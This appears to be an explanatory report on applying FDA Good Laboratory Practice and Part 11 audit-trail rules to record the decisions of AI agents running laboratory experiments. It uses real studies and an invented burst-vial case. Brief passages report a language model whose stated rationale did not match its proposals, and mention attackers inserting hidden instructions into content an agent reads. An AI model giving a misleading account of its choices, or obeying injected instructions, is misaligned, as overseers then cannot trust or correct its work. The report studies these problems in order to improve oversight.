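# Good Laboratory Practice and data-integrity rules as a model for logging the decisions of AI agents in laboratories

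## What the laboratory record rules require and why they were written

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for planning, performing, recording, archiving and reporting non-clinical safety studies, which are the tests on animals, plants, cells and microorganisms that manufacturers use to show that a drug, food additive or other product is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies GLP to the products it regulates through Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58). 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA treats electronic records and signatures as equal to paper ones. Regulators often summarize the qualities of a sound record as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate.

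Good Laboratory Practice and data-integrity rules are both meant to let an inspector who arrives years after a study has ended work out from the records who did what, when and why. The rules were written for studies in which people make the choices, most of them in a signed plan before the work starts. AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan steps and act through software tools or instruments, now choose and run some laboratory experiments. Whether records kept under rules of this kind could also show which agent, model version and instructions led to a given experiment depends on what the rules require today and on the failures that led the FDA to write them.

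### Industrial Bio-Test and the origin of GLP

Manufacturers test their own products and send the results to the FDA, which took those results largely on trust until the mid-1970s. Sherwin Gardner, then the FDA's acting commissioner, described the old practice to a Senate subcommittee on 10 March 1977 (U.S. Senate, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977). Reviewers had assumed that the evidence in an application reflected good professional science. They read the report, judged the methods it described, and almost never looked at work in progress.

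A survey by FDA field staff between 1972 and 1974 first showed the need for inspections, according to the agency's web page *HFP Bioresearch Monitoring Program*. In July 1975, FDA witnesses told Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee that they questioned the integrity of data from the drug company Searle, The Cancer Letter reported. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an article on the final GLP rule, reports that a limited series of laboratory inspections that year found careless experiments, badly trained employees, and unreviewed or omitted data. By the time of the 1977 hearing, the FDA had recommended grand jury inquiries into Searle and a second firm, Biometrics.

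The largest case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois, that tested chemicals on animals for many clients. In the last week of June 1976, two FDA scientists, Adrian Gross and Manfred Hein, went there with a field investigator to examine a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that Syntex sold as Naprosyn. The FDA had approved the drug only three months earlier, and the rat study appeared to be its only long-term cancer study. The inspectors found uncertain animal identification, poor information on survival, missing original records and careless pathology. IBT had departed from the study's protocol. It also had not told Syntex about some of the tumours its staff had seen, so the FDA did not learn of them either.

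Records of other IBT studies were no better. IBT had tested triclocarban, the antibacterial ingredient in most deodorant soaps, for Monsanto. Gross told the senators that IBT had moved animals from one part of that study to another and numbered them in a way no one could follow. As a result, even after at least two meetings with the laboratory, his staff could not establish how many animals had been in the study, or how many had been caged alone and how many in groups. In another IBT study, which the drug company Sandoz had written to the FDA about, 22 percent of the animals that died had decomposed too far to be examined. The records showed some animals dying more than once and others disappearing and reappearing, and IBT had kept only part of the original data. Gross also concluded that IBT's report on the drug isoprinosine was "replete with false information", though the FDA's drug bureau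 had not yet reached a position on it.

Much of the hearing concerned Naprosyn, about which the FDA could now say very little. Richard Crout, who directed the drug bureau, based his legal case for withdrawing the drug on untrue statements on a material point in its application, and insisted that he was not alleging the drug was dangerous. Gross thought Syntex's reconstruction of the data suggested an excess of tumours, at borderline statistical significance, but the bureau did not adopt his view. Nobody could settle the matter from the surviving records. Results from Syntex's repeat study were not due until late 1978, and the drug stayed on sale during the withdrawal procedure. The FDA could not find out which other products were affected, because IBT would not hand over a full list of its studies and no law let the agency compel it to.

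On 21 October 1983, after a criminal case that had taken years, a federal judge in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government (Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 1983). The EPA had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT data, and many of those products then had to go through lengthy retesting.

Congress and the FDA moved faster. The 1977 budget gave the agency 606 posts and $16.4 million for the first year of a programme to monitor research, and on 19 November 1976 the FDA published a draft of the GLP rules. It issued the final rule on 22 December 1978, effective 20 June 1979. Industry had objected, above all to requiring every laboratory to have an independent unit to check its studies. More than 100 comments criticised that section, according to excerpts from the rule's preamble in the *Follow-up letter to CDRH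 Director Daniel Schultz* from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Some commenters predicted that the expense would close small laboratories, and others that the unit would interfere with study leaders' scientific judgment. Commissioner Donald Kennedy kept the requirement. He accepted that the rules would raise the cost of testing but considered the added assurance worth it.

The one contemporary estimate of that cost came from the president of a large contract laboratory. The FDA reported it in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979), a set of answers to questions from industry. He said a long-term rat study that had cost about $80,000 three years earlier now cost nearly $250,000, and he attributed half of the increase to GLP, which would be about $85,000 a study. This was an interested party's guess, and the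 FDA had made no estimate of its own.

It is harder to say how common bad studies had been. When Gardner testified, the FDA had reports from 12 of the laboratories in a pilot round of inspections. Nine needed no action, and he told the senators that the problem might be less serious than the agency had feared. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to simplify the rule, went further and called the problems found before 1976 the exception. By then the agency had evaluated 710 inspection reports. Seventy-two percent showed few or no substantial deviations, 23 percent showed minor to significant ones that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4 percent showed major ones. Most of those laboratories knew what the inspectors would look for, so the figures are better evidence of how they behaved under the rule than of how they had behaved before it.

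Other regulators followed the FDA closely. The EPA set GLP standards for pesticides and industrial chemicals in 1983 and described them as consistent with the FDA's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, issued its Principles of GLP in the early 1980s and revised them in 1997. The trade magazine Contract Pharma describes the OECD text as very similar to the FDA rule. A side-by-side comparison by the FDA shows that the OECD text applies more widely, covering pesticides, cosmetics and industrial chemicals as well as medicines, veterinary drugs, and food and feed additives.

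### The working parts of Part 58

The current text of eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope* applies Part 58 to studies that support, or are meant to support, an application to the FDA for permission to research or market a product. Part 58 does not cover basic exploratory work. For the studies it covers, the rule assigns duties to named people and ties each duty to a document. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) sets out the details.

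Every study has one study director, a scientist or other professional whom the laboratory's management appoints before the work begins. The director has overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for the interpretation, analysis, documentation and reporting of its results. In the words of the rule, the director is "the single point of study control". Other people feed the animals, read the slides and run the statistics, and the scientists among them sign their own reports, but an inspector can look to one person to answer for the whole study.

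The director works from a protocol, the approved written plan. It states the study's purpose, the substance under test, the species, number, sex and weight range of the animals, the experimental design and its measures against bias, each dose in milligrams per kilogram, the type and frequency of measurements, the records to keep and the proposed statistics. The study legally begins on the day the director signs the protocol. The laboratory documents any later change and the reason for it, such as a dose lowered in week six because it proved too high. The director signs and dates the amendment, which stays with the protocol. The director must also authorise any departure from the standard operating procedures, the laboratory's written methods for routine tasks. The laboratory keeps every past version of these procedures with its dates, so that a reader can see which method applied on a given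 day.

The FDA defines raw data as records that result from the original observations and activities of a study and are necessary for reconstructing and evaluating the study's report. Records in any form can qualify, including worksheets, memoranda, notes, photographs, printouts, dictated remarks and the output of automated instruments. If a technician jots an animal's weight on the back of a label and later copies it into a notebook, the label is the original record.

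Staff must record handwritten data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, date each entry on the day they make it, and sign or initial it. Whoever corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give the reason, and date and sign the change. For automated data collection, the laboratory must identify "the individual responsible for direct data input" at the time of the input. Any later change must leave the original entry visible and include the date, the reason and the responsible individual. This wording dates from a time when laboratory computers mostly received numbers that a person typed or an instrument produced.

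The quality assurance unit is separate from all of these people. Its members keep a master schedule of every study in the building, inspect each study at intervals while it runs, and immediately report any problem likely to affect the study's integrity to the director and to management. They check whether staff deviated from the protocol or the standard procedures without authorisation and documentation. At the end they compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement, included in the report, that gives the dates of their inspections. This comparison addresses the problem at IBT, where the laboratory's reports did not match its records. Members need to be independent only of the study they inspect. The FDA explained in 1984 that the unit need not be a permanent department, and that someone who works on one study may inspect another in which they have no part. FDA inspectors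 can see the unit's procedures and the dates of its inspections, but the rule exempts its findings from routine inspection, presumably so that its members will write frankly.

When the study closes, the study director ensures that the raw data, protocol, specimens and final report go into an archive. One identified person is responsible for the archive, only authorised staff may enter it, and it must have an index so that staff can find material quickly. The laboratory must usually keep the material for at least the shortest of three periods: two years after the FDA approves the application that the study supports, five years after submission, or, if the study was never submitted, two years after it ended. If the laboratory goes out of business, the records pass to the sponsor, the company that commissioned or submitted the study.

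The FDA enforces the rules mainly by refusing data. If a laboratory will not admit an inspector, the agency will not consider the study in support of an application. It can also disqualify the whole facility, after offering it a hearing, but only if it finds that the laboratory broke the rules, that the violations damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder steps, such as warnings or rejecting single studies, have not worked or probably would not. The FDA may then presume that any study from that facility is unacceptable, including those done before the disqualification, unless the applicant shows that the violations did not affect the study it relies on. Any legal duty to submit the study remains, so a company cannot use the disqualification to withhold an unfavorable result. Disqualification hurts the laboratory's business and the loss of data hurts its clients, so both have a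 commercial reason to make sure that even small record-keeping requirements, such as initialing a worksheet, are met.

### What Part 11 added

Part 58 could rely on the fact that a figure crossed out in ink stays on the page. But someone can overwrite a value in a database, and unless the software keeps the earlier value and a note of the change, the new number looks as if it had always been there. A computer can also let anyone with a shared password enter data under another person's name, or stamp an entry with the time on its clock even if the clock is wrong.

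Part 11, which the FDA issued in 1997, deals with these weaknesses. Its central provision is eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*. A closed system is one in which the people responsible for the content of the records also control who gets in. The stated aims are that records stay authentic, intact and, where appropriate, confidential, and that a signer cannot easily disown a signed record. (The regulation also has detailed requirements for electronic signatures.)

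The best-known control is the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log that the system itself must generate. It records when operators enter data and when anyone creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes may not hide earlier information. The laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, and FDA staff may read and copy it. The audit-trail paragraph of Part 11 does not require a reason for a change, but Part 58 does for GLP studies. A laboratory that relied only on its software's time stamps could show when a value changed but not the reason that Part 58 requires.

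The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) shows why this matters with an example from high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture and draws each component as a peak whose area gives the amount. An analyst has some freedom to set where the software starts and stops measuring a peak, and a small shift can turn a failing result into a passing one. The FDA therefore wants the audit trail for a run to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the peaks, and the details of any reprocessing, with a documented justification. Under its definition, an audit trail must allow someone to reconstruct how a record was created, changed or deleted.

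The same document defines metadata as the context a reader needs to understand a data value. The number "23", for example, is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. Other metadata include the time of the measurement, the person who ran the test, the instrument used and the sample number. The FDA also counts audit trails as metadata, and expects firms to keep the links between data and metadata secure and traceable for as long as they keep the record.

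Section 11.10 also allows only authorised individuals to enter the system, sign, alter a record or perform an operation. Where appropriate, the software must check that steps happen in the permitted order and that data or instructions come from a valid terminal or device. The people who build, maintain and use the system need suitable training, and the organisation needs written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

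Under the remaining controls, the laboratory must validate the system, which means documenting evidence that it works accurately, reliably and consistently as intended and can detect invalid or altered records. The laboratory must be able to give an inspector complete copies of records in both human-readable and electronic form, and it must protect records so they can be retrieved throughout the retention period. It must also control the system's documentation and keep a chronological history of its revisions.

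Part 11 governs how laboratories handle electronic records that other FDA regulations, including Part 58, already require. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would enforce Part 11 more narrowly. Part 11 does not determine what a laboratory must record, so if no other rule requires the reasons for a choice, an audit trail can be secure and still omit them.

### ALCOA and its legal standing

The five ALCOA terms are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a technician puts rat 17 on a balance on day 28 of a feeding study and reads 312 grams.

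- Attributable: the record connects the weight to the person who took it, and to the right animal and balance. The technician's initials, the rat's number and the balance's identification do this. An entry under a login that four people share does not.

- Legible: another person can read the entry, now and when an inspector calls. A first digit that might be a 3 or an 8 fails, and so does a correction that blots out the figure beneath it.

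- Contemporaneously recorded: the technician writes the weight down while the rat is on the balance. Filling in the week's weights from memory on Friday, each with its proper weekday beside it, produces a tidy page and a false one.

- Original, or a true copy: the laboratory keeps the first capture of the number, such as the balance's printout, or a copy that someone has verified against it. A retyped table is no substitute if the printout went into the bin.

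- Accurate: the balance did read 312 grams, it was in calibration, and nobody rounded the figure to bring it closer to the group average.

Part 58 never uses the acronym ALCOA, but it has requirements that correspond to all five terms: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Staff must initial each entry, which makes it attributable, and must record data promptly and legibly in ink. The definition of raw data and the provision for true copies cover originals. The study director is responsible for accuracy, and the quality assurance unit checks the final report against the raw data.

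The OECD's *Integrität von GLP-Daten* (2021), a German working translation of its advisory document No. 22 on GLP data integrity, also gives a longer version, ALCOA+, which adds four terms. Data should be complete, including records of the rats that died and the weighing that the technician repeated. They should be consistent, with dates, units and animal numbers that agree from one record to the next. They should be enduring, stored on a medium that will outlast the retention period, unlike thermal paper, which fades. And they should be available, so that the archivist can produce the day-28 weights when an inspector asks for them. The OECD considers that the longer list creates no new expectations, because managing data properly throughout their life already requires these four things.

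Document No. 22 is the fullest account of data integrity written specifically for GLP laboratories. It was prepared by a drafting group under British and French leadership that included members from the FDA and the EPA. It defines data to include raw data, metadata and every later transformation, because a reader needs all of them to reconstruct and evaluate what the laboratory did. Schumacher's *GLP: New Data Integrity Guideline*, a summary by the chairman of an industry group on data integrity, highlights two practical points about audit trails. Staff must not be able to switch the trail off, or the trail must show that they did. Reviewers may work by exception, looking closely at unusual entries instead of reading every line, if they have the expertise and access to do so.

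The OECD also separates the integrity of data from their scientific quality. Measures that protect integrity let a reader trust that the record is complete and unaltered, but they cannot ensure that the data are fit for their purpose. If the protocol for the feeding study set the dose far too low to reveal harm, every weight recorded could satisfy all nine terms and the study would still be useless for judging safety.

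These texts differ in legal force. Part 58 and Part 11 are binding regulations. The FDA's 2018 document is guidance, which states the agency's current thinking and leaves a firm free to take another approach that satisfies the regulations. It also covers a different field, current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the rules for making drugs in 21 CFR Parts 210, 211 and 212. It ties each ALCOA term to sections of those rules, none of which governs a toxicology study. Document No. 22 addresses GLP laboratories, but it is advice from an OECD working party, to be read alongside national law. ALCOA itself is a memory aid. If a laboratory lets staff enter weights without initials in an FDA-regulated study, it has broken section 58.130(e) of Part 58, which the FDA can enforce.

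## What the existing rules would record when an agent chooses the experiment

Part 58 and Part 11 are both based on the assumption that a person has chosen the experiment before recording begins. In an agent-run laboratory, software chooses experiments during the study, often in response to a result from minutes earlier.

### How an agent-run laboratory picks an experiment

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the cycle of a self-driving laboratory. The system starts with a model of current knowledge, chooses the next experiment, turns that choice into instructions for the equipment, runs them, analyses the data, updates the model and begins again. People set the objective, the available actions and the operating limits. King places this arrangement at level 3 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5.

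A campaign at the University of Liverpool shows the steps in practice. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues had a language model search for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen under a lamp.

1. The chemists wrote an "experiment card", a structured file with the aim, the 25 ingredients, the permitted amounts of each and some joint limits. The liquids in one vial could not exceed 5 mL, for example, and no vial could contain both acid and base.
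2. The model, GPT-5.1, received the card, ten reference files and all earlier results, and proposed a batch of 16 mixtures along with its hypotheses.
3. A small program converted the batch into a text file of instructions, topped up each recipe with water, added control samples and put the file in a folder that the laboratory's scheduling software was watching.
4. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations that dispensed the ingredients, sealed and lit the vials, and measured the hydrogen.
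5. The program sent back the measurements and the amounts actually dispensed, and the model proposed the next batch.

A model's harness is the software around it that supplies its instructions, data, tools and permissions. The model's proposal, the harness's commands and the equipment's actions can all differ. Across 912 experiments, some chosen by people, 28 percent of the 143 solid doses missed their target by at least 0.2 mg, the spacing between the amounts on the card. Almost all the liquid doses were close to target.

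In many self-driving laboratories, a statistical optimiser proposes the next experiment. The usual method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a model to the results so far. For each untried condition x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A formula called the acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the laboratory runs the condition with the highest score. One simple version is μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ favours conditions with more uncertain predictions. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60 percent at 80 °C, with an uncertainty of 5, and 52 percent at 100 °C, with an uncertainty of 12. If κ is 1, the scores are 65 and 64, so the optimiser picks 80 °C. Raising κ to 2 changes the scores to 70 and 76, and the optimiser picks 100 °C instead.

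Anyone with the same data, software, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the outcome of any random steps) can repeat this calculation and should reach the same choice. Some systems already save much of what a reader would need to follow it. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimisation service that stores the acquisition function and its value, along with the model's predictions and uncertainty, for every suggestion.

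A laboratory that reran a language model to find out why it had made a choice might well get a different one, so the choice cannot be checked this way. Yeow and colleagues restarted their campaign 20 times from the same checkpoint, with the same card, files, history and model, and the batches differed. The restarts resembled one another more once the model had results to work from. On a normalised scale, the average distance between the centres of two repeated batches was 0.18 at the start of the campaign and 0.07 after 23 batches. But the combination of ingredients that later won the first phase appeared in only 2 of the 320 mixtures proposed at the start, both from a single restart.

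The agent's choice also may not have followed from the data. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had language-model agents choose experiments on genes and molecules, then replaced the true results with randomly shuffled ones. The agents performed just as well, which suggests that they relied on knowledge from their training. Those were open-source models, and the finding may not hold for others. At Liverpool, GPT-5.1 was given 23 batches of results and included the winning combination in 194 of 320 proposals. Even so, it is hard to tell how much the model relied on the measured yields and how much it repeated recipes it had already seen.

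### An invented case: experiment 37

In this invented case, a chemist asks an agent to find the conditions that give the highest yield in a reaction, using a screen of 96 experiments in small sealed vials. The agent is a language model in a harness that can send instructions to a dispensing robot and a heating block. The agent chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the previous ones. The chemist acts as study director and starts the screen under a personal login.

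The first 36 experiments use toluene as the solvent, at 80 °C. At 2:14 on the third night, the agent submits experiment 37, which changes the solvent to acetonitrile and raises the temperature to 120 °C. Acetonitrile boils at about 82 °C, so pressure builds up in the sealed vial, and the vial bursts while nobody is in the room. The day before, the supplier had updated the model behind the agent without changing the product name, so experiment 37 came from a different model than the early experiments did.

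In the morning the chemist needs to know whether the agent requested 120 °C, the harness corrupted a request for a lower temperature, or the heating block overshot. If the agent did request 120 °C, the chemist also needs to know why, and whether the old model would have done the same.

### What each clause would capture

Part 58 would not legally apply to an exploratory screen like this one. But a laboratory could adopt its clauses voluntarily, and they give a fair indication of what a GLP-style record would contain.

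Section 58.120 governs the protocol. To write one as a toxicologist would, the chemist would list all 96 combinations of solvent and temperature and sign the list. If experiment 37 was not on the list, running it would require a signed amendment that gave a reason. Of the clauses tested here, only section 58.120 requires a reason for choosing a different experiment.

The recorded reason would be the director's, but the director was asleep at 2:14. An amendment signed the next morning would contain either the chemist's best guess at why the agent had changed the solvent or a copy of whatever explanation the agent had written. Such explanations can be wrong. In one late batch at Liverpool, the mixtures GPT-5.1 proposed did not match the rationale it gave for them. The model had returned to the amount of platinum solution that worked best under an hour of light, although the chemists had since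 cut the exposure to 15 minutes and more platinum now worked better. Yeow and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the stated reason with the recipes, so even a mistaken reason was worth recording.

Section 58.130(e) requires a laboratory using automated data collection to name whoever enters the data. Part 58 defines "person" broadly enough to include companies, universities and government agencies, but this clause uses the word "individual", and a software agent does not obviously fit either term. The laboratory would probably enter the chemist's name. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a Toronto laboratory, where an agent chose which samples to measure and the software attributed actions to the logged-in owner of the project. The chemist's name helps establish who is responsible for the run, but it is a false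 record of who picked acetonitrile.

Section 58.130(e) applies to data, and an instruction to heat a vial to 120 °C does not clearly count as data. The section would require a reason if someone later changed the recorded temperature from 120 °C to 80 °C, but not for the original choice of 120 °C.

On a broader reading, an agent's log of its own choices could count as raw data if an inspector would need it to reconstruct the study, and the laboratory would then have to archive it. But the definition of raw data covers only records that exist, so it does not require anyone to build an agent that writes down its reasons.

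Part 11 covers timing better. Under section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the audit trail must log the time of "operator entries and actions" that affect a record. The section does not define "operator". If the term covers the agent's account, the trail would show that an instruction for experiment 37 entered the queue at 2:14 and that nobody edited it afterwards. If it covers only people, a laboratory could argue that the agent's instructions need no entry. That argument would defeat the purpose of the clause, and an inspector would probably reject it, but the wording does not rule it out.

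On either reading, the audit trail begins when a record changes. Section 11.10(e) does not require the laboratory to keep a record of what led the model to choose acetonitrile, because that happened earlier. The trail would also omit the supplier's update, which changed no record in the laboratory's system.

Section 11.10 also requires checks on the order of steps, on the user's authority and, where appropriate, on the device an instruction comes from. Experiment 37 would have passed them all because it came from a permitted account, through the usual connection, after experiment 36. The Toronto software had similar checks, which refused or deferred 12 requests during a campaign in which the agent made 465 tool calls. They did so for routine reasons, such as a full queue or a sample already waiting in it. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument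 but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

| Clause | What it would capture of experiment 37 | What it would leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| § 58.120, protocol and amendments | The signed list of planned conditions; a signed change with a reason, if the director wrote one | The agent's own grounds for the change |
| § 58.130(e), automated data | The chemist's name; the reason for any later edit to the data | That software made the choice; which model and prompt it used |
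| § 58.33(c), unforeseen events | The burst vial and what the laboratory did about it | What led the agent to those conditions |
| § 11.10(e), audit trail | When the instruction entered the system and whether anyone changed it | Why the agent gave it; the previous day's model update |
| § 11.10(f)–(h), system checks | Nothing directly, since these are checks and the instruction would have passed | Whether the solvent and temperature were safe together |

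With these records and the heating block's own readings, the chemist could probably establish that the heating block received an instruction for 120 °C and carried it out, and so was not at fault. The records would not show whether the agent chose badly or the harness mistranslated its proposal, because no clause specifically requires the laboratory to keep the proposal as the model produced it.

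### Approving a decision rule instead of a list

These gaps all arise because GLP relies on the protocol to record the important choices, so records made during the study need to cover only conduct. In a feeding study, a technician who gives rat 17 a dose of 50 mg/kg records the dose but not the reason, which is in the protocol. The study director chose the dose and signed for it months earlier. An agent makes the important choices during the run, after the signature, so the clause that requires reasons does not cover them.

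The director could sign an amendment before every experiment, but that would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. According to a summary by Möller and colleagues, a human team in the Liverpool study spent 34.7 working hours on reasoning across 160 experiments, while the model took about one hour. In Toronto, the agent once went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

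A protocol could define a search space (the conditions the agent may try) and a rule for choosing among them, instead of listing each experiment. Regulated toxicology already has a test that works like this. OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022) describes an "up-and-down" procedure for estimating the LD50, the dose that would kill half the animals. The laboratory doses one animal at a time, usually 48 hours apart. If nothing is known about the substance's lethality, the first animal gets 175 mg/kg. If it survives, the next dose is about 3.2 times as high, and if it dies, the next dose is lower by the same factor. By default, the doses come from a fixed series: 1.75, 5.5, 17.5, 55, 175, 550 and 2,000 mg/kg.

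The test ends when it meets any one of three conditions:

- three animals in a row survive at the highest dose;
- the outcome switches between survival and death five times within six consecutive animals;
- at least four animals have followed the first switch, and a statistical comparison shows that the estimate is good enough.

An inspector with the protocol and the list of deaths can check every dose, even though nobody can say in advance which doses the fourth or fifth animal will get. If the first animal survived 175 mg/kg and the second died at 550, the third should have received 175 again, and a record showing 55 would need an explanation. Staff may delay a dose until they are confident that the previous animal will live, but the rule determines the dose. The EPA accepts this procedure in place of the traditional test, according to its *TSCA acute oral toxicity*. So regulators do not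 insist on knowing every dose beforehand, provided that the rule for choosing it is fixed.

A statistical optimiser could fit the same pattern. The protocol would state the permitted solvents and temperatures, the type of model, the acquisition function, the value of κ, the random seed and the total number of experiments. An inspector could then feed in the first 36 results and check whether the optimiser would have chosen acetonitrile at 120 °C, just as they could check a multiplication by 3.2, though with more arithmetic.

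When the agent is a language model, this approach covers the limits on its choices but not the rule it uses to choose. The Toronto study is the closest real example. Before the campaign, the researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. The agent then chose freely within those limits. About 20 minutes later, the researcher decided that every sample should be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design. Under GLP, the change would have needed a signed amendment.

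Changing an agent's budget may also change how it searches. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored data to the agent under various budgets. When it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. With tighter budgets, it typically reached that sample at about the seventh. They ran the largest budget only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

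Approving a search space can also make the record worse. Suppose the chemist's protocol had allowed toluene or acetonitrile at any temperature from 60 to 120 °C. Experiment 37 would then have been within the plan. There would have been no amendment for the director to sign and no deviation for the quality assurance unit to find, so the one requirement to give a reason would not have applied. Something similar happened at Liverpool, where the card allowed up to 5 mL of ascorbic acid solution. GPT-5.1 once called for 3 mL, an amount it had never tried, and gave no explicit reason.

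Joint limits would help. The Liverpool card ruled out acid and base in the same vial, and the chemist's protocol could have ruled out heating any solvent above its boiling point in a sealed vial, which would have prevented this accident. But limits only exclude dangers that somebody thought of beforehand, and they don't show why the agent chose any particular experiment they allow.

One way round the problem is to keep the language model away from the individual choices. In the Óptima system of Möller and colleagues, a language-model agent sets up the campaign and a separate program runs the repeated optimisation with consistent settings. In a five-day chemistry campaign on real equipment, the system raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent over 23 experiments. A study director could approve the optimiser's settings as the decision rule and leave routine choices to the optimiser. However, the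 agent can also revise the campaign or propose experiments itself when it judges this is warranted. Each intervention would need to be treated like a protocol amendment under GLP. These interventions are likely to come when something unusual has happened, which is when an inspector would most want to know the reason.

If the language model makes the individual choices, the rule that the director approves consists of the model, the prompt (everything the model receives as input when it chooses) and the harness settings. A protocol that gave only the product name would omit most of that rule. In the invented case, the supplier updated the model the day before experiment 37. If the protocol had specified the model version, the update would have counted as a change to the protocol, and section 58.120 would have required the director to document and sign it.

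## Identifying the agent, the model version and the prompt

A laboratory record is attributable only if each person who works on it has a separate login. If analysts share credentials, nobody can tell which of them changed a result. In its 2018 guidance on drug manufacturing, the FDA therefore accepts shared accounts only for viewing data, and requires a personal login even for checking a colleague's work.

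An entry that attributes experiment 37 to "system" or "AI" has the same fault. Over the three nights of the invented screen, either word would cover the model before the supplier's update, the model after it, the harness and any other agent in the building. Bradley writes in *Audit Trail Requirements for AI-Assisted Laboratory Systems*, a partly AI-written article in the trade magazine Lab Manager, that inspectors flag such entries as failures of attributability. The comparison with shared logins holds, although the article cites no inspection report and the audit-trail clause of Part 11 does not mention models.

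*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry source in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service. The rest let agents use a person's credentials, as the chemist did by starting the screen under a personal login. These figures describe businesses in general, and laboratories may differ.

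### The data originator as a precedent

The FDA's *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations* (2013) uses the term "data originator" for the source of each value in a clinical trial's electronic case report form, whether that source is a person or a machine. Its examples include investigators, patients, electrocardiograph (ECG) machines and automated laboratory reporting systems. When an ECG machine sends a reading straight to the form, the software should automatically record the machine as the originator, for instance by name and type, along with the patient, date and time.

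FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) keeps the idea of a data originator. The originator may be a person, a computer system, a health-record system or a digital health technology such as a glucose sensor, as long as it is authorised to enter, change or transmit data. The sponsor keeps a list of authorised originators for inspectors to see. A laboratory could add its agents to such a list, and its audit trail could then record the agent's account, instead of the chemist's, as the source of the 120 °C instruction.

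Under the 2013 guidance, a radiologist who enters an assessment of a scan directly into the form is the originator. If the radiologist sends a report and the investigator copies it into the form, the investigator becomes the originator and must keep the report as the source. By the same reasoning, a chemist who typed an agent's suggestion into the robot's software would properly appear as the originator of the entry, but the laboratory would have to keep the agent's original output.

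The data originator is a limited precedent for agents, though. An originator supplies an observation, such as a glucose level, and neither document covers a machine that decides which experiment to run. Both are non-binding and concern clinical trials, not GLP studies. Under the 2024 guidance, an audit trail should still identify "the individual making the change". Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems*, a law firm's summary, notes that the guidance does not address AI.

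The guidance also recommends too little detail for identifying an AI agent. A glucose sensor does only one thing, so an inspector can learn most of what matters from its name and type. For health-record systems, the FDA accepts the system's name alone, because sponsors need not trace every user and device that entered data into it. If an agent were identified only by the name of its system, an inspector would learn little more than from an entry reading "AI".

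### What the laboratory has to pin down

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated to it. Two agents can share a model and differ in everything else, so a laboratory would need details from all four levels to identify what chose an experiment.

| Item | What to record | What it could settle about experiment 37 |
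|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and dated version, or a hash of the weights for an open model | Whether the choice came from the old model or the updated one |
| Harness | Software version | Whether the code that translated the proposal had changed |
| Standing instructions | The full text | Whether anyone had told the agent to stay below a solvent's boiling point |
| Full input | Everything the model received for this choice, including earlier messages and results | Whether the model saw the first 36 results correctly |
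| Tools and permissions | The instruments and databases the agent could use, with their limits | Whether the agent could have looked up the boiling point |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness, and the random seed if there is one | How much chance could have affected the choice |
| Source of the task | The person or agent that delegated it, and on what terms | Who allowed or requested the change of solvent |

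A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers can identify the model by hashing its weights, the numbers that training produced. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different string. An inspector with the same file can repeat the calculation. The laboratory should hash the files that the software loaded, because a compressed copy of a model, or one with a small add-on from further training, may have the same name but behave differently.

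A hash can also confirm that an archived prompt is the one the agent received. The laboratory still has to keep the text, because nobody can recover the instructions from a 64-character hash. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the level of configuration, where an attacker can insert instructions or misuse tools without changing the model. If the agent had read a web page containing hidden instructions before it chose acetonitrile, a record of only the model version and standing instructions would not include the cause.

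Bradley proposes a shorter list for AI-generated records: the model version, a reference to the input data, the human reviewer and some context about the output. This list is Bradley's interpretation of the rules and does not appear in Part 11. It also omits the harness, one of the three things the chemist suspected the morning after the accident.

### Product names, aliases and hosted models

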